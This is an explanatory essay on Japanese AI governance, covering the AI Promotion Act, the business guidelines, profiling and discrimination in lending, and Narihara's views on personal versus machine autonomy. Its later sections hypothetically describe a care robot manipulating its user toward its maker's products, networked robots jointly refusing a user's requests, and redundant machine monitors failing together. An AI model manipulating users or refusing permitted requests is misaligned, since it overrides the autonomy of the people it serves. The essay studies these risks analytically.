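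The ministries call this method "agile governance", meaning continual adjustment of rules and controls as technology and society change. The idea comes from the economy ministry's programme, which is closely associated with the lawyer Hiroki Habuka. It partly resembles Narihara's wish for legislators to learn from results, but he does not mention it in his remarks of 2022 or 2025. The ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回）合同会議 議事概要* (2024) also does not list him among those present at the joint meeting of 14 March 2024, a month before the guidelines were published.

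### The AI Promotion Act

The government submitted the bill for the AI Promotion Act to parliament on 28 February 2025, and parliament passed it that May. Hirano, by then chair of the study group, had served on the panel whose interim report formed the basis of the bill. He told the March 2025 meeting that the bill was very broad. He thought its main achievement was to set up a headquarters under the prime minister to coordinate the ministries, and that the business guidelines would help supply the detail.

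The Act gives the state a legal basis for investigating incidents and asking companies about their AI systems and services. But it contains no penalties, so a company that answers poorly does not risk a fine under the Act. Yamano, a ministry official, told the same meeting that the guidelines might in future work together with measures based on the law. He added that the government might still have to consider approaches other than soft law to make transparency and accountability effective.

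The official position abroad was firmer. At a ministry meeting in December 2025, the ministry's negotiator, Teramura, said that people in South-East Asia often asked him where Japan stood, given the EU's stricter rules. He said he told them that Japan wanted to promote innovation and avoid regulation as far as possible, and that they often agreed (*ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第28回）議事概要*, 2025). But hard law still applies to AI in Japan through the statutes for particular industries. Hirano noted at the meeting that the ministries in charge of those statutes would work out the details for their own fields. Another member, Nakagawa, wanted a guide matching the general principles to the industry laws.

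Later that month the government adopted its first basic plan for AI and a set of official guidelines under the Act. These did not replace the guidelines for business. According to the ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第29回）議事概要* (2026), Hirano said in February 2026 that the government had told parliament that existing guidelines would remain in effect. A Japanese company therefore has a law with few duties, official guidelines that cover the whole field, and longer guidelines for business that contain most of the practical advice. Narihara attended both study group meetings, but the minutes attribute no remarks to him.

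The new law has not always made rule-making more open. In June 2026 the government allowed less than a week for comments on the draft of its second basic plan. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見*, objected that this was too short to gather the views of industry and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the official guidelines. The government adopted the plan in July. Earlier consultations, on the secretariat's 2016 issues paper and on the merged guidelines in 2024, had each lasted about a month. Soft law draws much of its legitimacy from participation, because no parliament votes on the text, so a consultation of a few days weakens that legitimacy even if the law did not require one.

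### Whether companies follow the guidelines

The ministry's best evidence for its approach is a survey of businesses, which it presented to the study group in February 2026. Of the respondents, 81% knew of the AI Guidelines for Business and 46% used them, mostly to write internal rules and analyse risks. Company-wide use had risen from 19% to 35% in a year. At the same meeting SoftBank, the telecommunications company, described how it used the guidelines to screen AI projects, conduct internal audits and train staff. The AI Governance Association, an industry body, had built a self-assessment tool based partly on the guidelines. Its members' results showed weaknesses in transparency and staffing, so it held study sessions on these subjects.

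This is good evidence that companies read the guidelines and that some have changed their procedures, but weaker evidence about their conduct. An official admitted that the ministry had not defined "use" and had left respondents to interpret the word. Ochiai, a lawyer in the group, thought the figure might be too low. Financial companies, for example, follow an industry safety standard that incorporates parts of the guidelines, and may not realise where those parts came from. If so, the guidelines have more influence than the survey shows, but these companies cannot easily recognise that influence as government policy. The minutes contain no figures on whether companies that follow the guidelines cause less harm than others.

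Members also found gaps in the incentives. Sakuma, of the AI Governance Association, said in December 2025 that companies could easily measure an AI failure that cut into their own sales, but that violations of outsiders' human rights did not fit well into the same risk framework. Companies might neglect these violations, he said, because they had little effect on short-term revenue. He hoped that pressure from investors would eventually help. This is perhaps the strongest criticism of the voluntary approach, because it leaves the people with the least influence over the company exposed, like the passer-by in the crime-prediction example.

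Hayashi, Narihara's other co-editor, asked in March 2025 whether a company that had looked for risks properly but missed one would escape liability. Yamano replied that the guidelines would make it easier to build sound internal controls, but he did not promise any exemption. He also suggested that developers of the most advanced models had a reason to cooperate in the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan launched in 2023, because its reporting scheme lets them show the world what they are doing. Concern for reputation may be enough to influence a large laboratory, but it does little to restrain a careless company that few people have heard of.

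The ministries published version 1.2 of the business guidelines in March 2026 after considering more than 150 comments. They added definitions of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and of physical AI, such as robots. They also clarified that a company that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further, counts as a developer for that work. While preparing this version, officials assumed that people set an agent's goals and the agent decides only how to reach them. They expected to revisit this assumption if agents began to alter one another's goals.

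The problem that had led the Conference to write guidance for users came up again in this revision. Hayashi pointed out in February 2026 that agents can learn and optimise themselves while running and then behave in ways their designers did not foresee. The guidelines rely on periodic reviews and audits by people, but he thought agents would need real-time technical monitoring that could cut off unlawful or unethical behaviour. Fujimoto, a ministry official, agreed that the existing division into developers, providers and users might place too much of the burden on providers, and said the ministry might have to add a fourth role, the AI operator. Hirano was wary of redesigning this division because the Act and companies' own arrangements are also based on the three roles, but he thought the ministries could not avoid the question.

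## Profiling, discrimination and personal autonomy

The crime-prediction system in the 2019 guidelines is an example of profiling. Since leaving the ministry in 2018, Narihara has written about how such systems affect individuals. That year he contributed to a book on AI and the constitution, edited by the constitutional scholar Tatsuhiko Yamamoto (山本龍彦), and published a short piece on the person as a subject of data, according to KAKEN. He later wrote about discrimination by algorithms, and then about robots that take part in their users' decisions.

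### Between privacy and equality

In December 2022 Narihara spoke to a study group at the economy ministry. His slides, *アルゴリズム・データによる差別とその法的統制* (2022), use the definition of profiling from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Under that definition, profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things like a person's work performance, finances, health, tastes or movements.

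One of his Japanese examples was Rikunabi, a job-search site that had sold employers predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down an offer. The students had little reason to expect that their browsing would be used to score them for employers. After the case, the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's data protection authority, revised its guidelines. A company that analyses people's behaviour must now describe its purpose precisely enough for them to foresee what it will do. In one of the Commission's model statements, a company says it will calculate a credit score from a person's behaviour and pass it to third parties. Customers who read this learn that a score will exist, but not what it is or whether it is fair.

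The harm is only partly a loss of secrecy. In another of Narihara's cases, a website showed the names and addresses of bankrupt people on a map. Japan's official gazette prints the names of bankrupts, so the site revealed little that was secret. In November 2022 the Commission still ordered the operator to stop supplying the data, because the map would foreseeably lead an unlimited number of people to discriminate against those on it.

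The Act on the Protection of Personal Information protects "the rights and interests of individuals" without defining them. Narihara says these interests include privacy, freedom from discrimination and protection from selection based on data. He connects the Act to Article 13 of the constitution, which requires respect for people as individuals.

His 2023 article "Discrimination and selection: between privacy and data protection" (差別と選別) is also about selection (選別). Classic discrimination treats people worse because of something like race or sex. Data can also sort people by features that no equality law mentions, such as when they shop. Whether that is unjust depends on the feature's relevance to the decision. Narihara told the study group that judging this requires a standard of value, according to the economy ministry's *第７回 プラットフォームエコノミクス研究会 議事要旨* (2022).

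Someone at the meeting asked who should apply the standard. Narihara answered that data protection law alone could not settle the matter, because the question calls for a moral and constitutional judgement. The company handling the data would judge first and the courts last, with others involved as well. In 2020 he had proposed much the same order for online platforms. But a company will tend to regard any feature that improves its predictions as relevant, and a court can disagree only if someone discovers the feature and sues.

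Statistical accuracy does not settle the question either. Maeda (2021), in *アルゴリズムの判断はいつ差別になるのか*, examined COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and argued that an algorithm can discriminate in much the same way as a human. Researchers still dispute whether COMPAS is fair.

Narihara also wrote a 2023 chapter on privacy 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 for a volume on freedom edited by Keigo Komamura. Japanese scholars had divided privacy into generations before. In *プライバシー・個人情報保護の新世代*, Miyashita described the first generation as the right to be let alone and the second as the right to control information about oneself, and thought a new generation had already begun.

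The right to control one's own information has long been the leading theory among Japan's constitutional scholars, but the Supreme Court has never used the phrase, as Yamamoto noted in Sogabe and Yamamoto (2020), *自己情報コントロール権をめぐって*. Masahiro Sogabe, his partner in that dialogue, denies that it is a fundamental right. Saito, in *プライバシーにおける「自律」と「信頼」*, explains that the theory originally separated facts close to a person's moral existence from external facts about her. He would protect the external facts through duties of trust between private parties, partly to keep the facts close to her moral existence safe.

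Profiling makes that separation hard to maintain, because a model can infer an illness or a political belief from a list of purchases. Another participant pointed out to Narihara in 2022 that consent has a further limit, since a person who discloses nothing can still suffer discrimination because of what similar people have disclosed. Narihara replied that scholars call this "group privacy" and that some expert guidelines in Japan take account of it, but he did not name a law that dealt with it.

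### A loan application

In 2023 Narihara and the lawyer Takayuki Matsuo (松尾剛行) published a paper on discrimination and fairness in finance (AIによる差別と公平性). They had earlier helped translate a book on privacy by the American scholar Daniel Solove. Matsuo (2024) explained in *生成AIと法律実務*, a lecture to Tokyo lawyers, that the paper deals with remedies for discrimination that results when one private party uses AI on another. He gave lending as an example. If a bank's past decisions reflect the prejudices of its staff, a model that learns from those decisions will reproduce those prejudices.

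Suppose equal numbers of people from two districts apply for loans and would repay equally well, but the bank's staff approved 80% of applications from one district and 40% from the other. A model trained to imitate the staff will give applicants from the second district lower scores. Training it on repayments instead helps only partly, because the bank has repayment records only for the people it approved. It has half as many records from the second district, so the model's predictions there are likely to be less reliable.

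In his 2022 talk, Narihara classed biased records as a problem of data, along with unrepresentative samples and inaccurate predictions. An algorithm's design can also discriminate, whether or not its makers intend it to. He treated judging people by their attributes as a separate cause, citing an essay by Yamamoto on whether robots and AI take away human dignity. Even an accurate model can raise this problem. A reliable loan applicant may pay more or be refused because people with similar attributes have defaulted, without anyone considering her as an individual.

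However, a bank must distinguish between borrowers by risk to run a sustainable business, according to *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor. AI may also open finance to people who have so far been excluded from it, which is the starting point of *AIを用いた金融取引から生ずる民法上の諸問題に関する検討* (Shiraishi, 2023), a civil law study.

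Narihara warned that deleting sex and race from the records may not end the discrimination, because address and occupation may correlate with them. At the same meeting, Kyohei Okumura of Northwestern University used a mathematical framework to give another reason for caution. In it, adding information about group membership widens the range of possible outcomes, so that one group can gain without the other losing. If the law forbids the use of that information, it can be better to forbid correlated data too.

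Okumura also showed that a designer might sensibly give up accuracy for fairness only when the data are skewed, meaning that the same group gets the more accurate predictions whichever group the algorithm is built to serve best. There was not yet a theoretical test for whether a given set of data is skewed. Narihara told the group that the constitution does not absolutely forbid the use of data on sex or race, and allows it where it is truly necessary, as in affirmative action.

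Japanese law limits discrimination by a private company such as a bank in several indirect ways. Article 14 of the constitution forbids discrimination by race, creed, sex, social status or family origin, but it directly binds only the state. Courts apply its values to private parties through the Civil Code. In the Nissan case of 1981, which Narihara cites, the Supreme Court struck down a company rule that made women retire earlier than men. It relied on Article 90 of the Code, which voids legal acts contrary to public policy.

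That article is of little help to a rejected borrower, because a refusal leaves no contract to invalidate. She would probably have to claim damages under Article 709, the general rule on unlawful harm. She would need to show why the bank refused her, and the reason may lie inside a model she cannot examine. The statutes that directly prohibit discrimination apply only to particular fields. Narihara lists labour law and the Telecommunications Business Act, neither of which governs an ordinary loan.

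The personal information law does apply to the bank. It requires consent before a company acquires sensitive data such as a person's race, creed or medical history. Its 2020 amendment also banned uses of data that may encourage unlawful or unjust acts, and allowed people to demand that a company stop using their data if the use threatens their rights or legitimate interests. One of the Commission's examples of a banned use is a recruiter using applicants' data to discriminate unlawfully against them solely because of their sex or nationality. That example is harder to apply to a lending model that doesn't use the applicant's sex but disadvantages women through other data.

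Inference creates another gap, because data that merely allow someone to infer a sensitive trait do not generally count as sensitive data, according to guidance for broadcasters quoted in a paper on profiling published by the ministry. The guidance adds that inferring such traits through large-scale analysis that goes beyond what viewers agreed to may still violate their privacy.

Narihara regards the Act as a preventive rule and thinks people need a separate remedy once discrimination has occurred, citing his 2022 chapter on how to confront "discrimination by AI". He named private law and industry-specific rules as possible sources of a remedy, and left open whether Japan needs new legislation.

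Matsuo was more specific about what lenders should do. They should be transparent and let applicants object to decisions as discriminatory. They should use AI only to assist a human, who checks its output, makes the decision and explains the reasons. Japanese law still leaves much of this to the lender. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), found no Japanese restrictions on profiling or automated decisions as such, and Legal 500's guide to Japanese AI law reports no general duty of human oversight. The GDPR, by contrast, gives people the right to object to profiling and not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions.

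Human review would not solve every problem Matsuo described. If a few lending systems dominate the market, every bank may refuse people with certain attributes, a situation he called a "virtual slum". The reviewer at each bank would see only one defensible refusal, so someone would have to compare decisions across banks to notice the pattern. A financial supervisor is better placed to do that than any applicant.

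The rules have continued to change since Narihara's talk. In February 2025 the Commission was considering whether to drop the requirement of prior consent for sensitive data used in AI development, according to a news report summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). This would let developers use more sensitive data. In October 2026 the law firm Oh-Ebashi published an article on an amendment to the Act that introduces monetary penalties, which would give banks a stronger reason to comply.

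### Personal and machine autonomy

Machines can also influence the decisions people make for themselves. In the lecture, Matsuo mentions advertising aimed at moments when a person finds it hard to judge properly, and people who come to rely on AI for many of their choices. Narihara discussed this problem in relation to robots in *Personal Autonomy and Machine Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on law and robots.

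Narihara begins with the meaning of "autonomous". Modern law rests on respect for each person as an autonomous individual, yet even lawyers use the word in several senses, according to the chapter's abstract. In engineering, a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous if it finds its way round a room without directions at each step, even though it does not choose the goal of cleaning the floor. Personal autonomy is the capacity to shape one's life by one's own decisions, including decisions about which goals are worth having.

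Narihara then examines how robots affect their users, drawing on the law of privacy and free expression. A robot can support a person's decisions and help carry them out, or it can control and manipulate how she makes them. The same care robot might help an older woman write to her friends when she can no longer manage alone, but also record who visits her and steer her towards its maker's products.

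Narihara concludes from the difference between the two kinds of autonomy that, given the present state of the technology, machine autonomy is valuable as a means of serving personal autonomy. On this view, the care robot should act without instructions when that helps the woman live as she wants, but its ability to act alone does not entitle it to override her.

The last step concerns robots connected by networks, which the ministry had called AI networking. Narihara expects that they will need checks and balances among several machines. The autonomy worth securing would then be the group's self-regulation, and the independence of each robot would matter less. For example, if the care robot ordered an unusual dose of medicine, a pharmacy's system could hold the order until someone checked it.

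Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, gives a more detailed account of how robots may affect their users. He agrees that they can help or harm, and says the balance will depend on their design, regulation and use. Robots could help people achieve more valuable ends, make more authentic choices and run their own lives better. They could also hinder each of these, make people's autonomy more vulnerable, or disrespect it. His account helps show how a robot that faithfully does what its user wants may, over some years, leave her less able to decide or act without it, a danger that a simple contrast between support and manipulation can miss.

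There is little evidence on such effects. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2025), in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, searched five databases and found only 22 empirical studies that met their criteria. The direction of the effects varied with the setting. Most of the studies concerned the robot's interface or a single task, and hardly any followed people's lives over time. The review also cites earlier work on an "automation conundrum," in which operators tend to lose track of the situation and become less able to take over as machines become more autonomous. This supports Narihara's distinction between the two kinds of autonomy, because an increase in one can reduce the other.

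Much of this research comes from psychology, where autonomy means the experience of acting willingly and in line with one's values. Glawe and colleagues note that this doesn't require independence, since an employee can feel autonomous under a demanding employer whose goals she shares. The definition suits a person who depends on a care robot. But a questionnaire about how free people feel could miss influences they haven't noticed.

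### Machines that check one another

One difficulty with Narihara's proposal for checks and balances, not taken from a published reply to the chapter, is that machines that check one another may fail together. If two systems each miss 10% of dangerous instructions and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of them. If the systems run on the same model or learned from the same data, they may miss nearly the same 10%, so the second system would add little protection.

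Matsuo's virtual slum shows how this could happen. Banks that all use similar software refuse the same people, even though they appear to judge applicants independently. Checks and balances assume that a court and a parliament have different powers and answer to different people. Two robots that receive the same update from one manufacturer are not separate in this way. The proposal would work better if the machines came from different makers, learned from different data and were controlled by different owners, but that is expensive, and market concentration makes it harder.

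Agreement among the machines could also become a problem for the user, because a group of robots might regulate itself very well and jointly refuse what she asks. Under Narihara's ranking, the group's self-regulation should also serve personal autonomy, so she would need a way to overrule the group or bring the dispute to another person. Some refusals would still be justified, for instance when her instruction would injure a neighbour, so the rules cannot let her overrule every refusal.

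### The moral status of machines

A separate question, also not taken from a published reply, is whether the instrumental view assumes that machines have no moral status and so cannot be wronged. It requires no view of machines' moral status if it claims only that machine autonomy is valuable when it serves people. But if it also claims that machine autonomy has no other value, it must assume that machines have no interest of their own in directing themselves.

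This premise leaves open whether a machine could have moral status. An animal that can suffer has a claim to decent treatment even if it has no life plan for others to respect. A machine could in principle be in the same position. Its owner would then owe it some consideration, but its ability to operate alone would still have only instrumental value.

Narihara limits his conclusion to the present state of the technology, so a different answer is possible if machines change. A court or legislature would need some test for recognising such a change. Until one exists, the limit is mainly a reason to reconsider the question from time to time.

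The law can protect a machine without waiting for that test, as it does for companies. In his 2022 talk Narihara asked how far a company can claim a right against discrimination, given that its nature and status differ from a person's. He referred to a restaurant operator that had sued the review site Tabelog over its scoring algorithm. The operator had won under competition law in the Tokyo District Court, but the Tokyo High Court later overturned the judgment. Such a claim doesn't depend on a company having dignity. A legislature could similarly protect some robots from interference for the sake of the people who rely on them.
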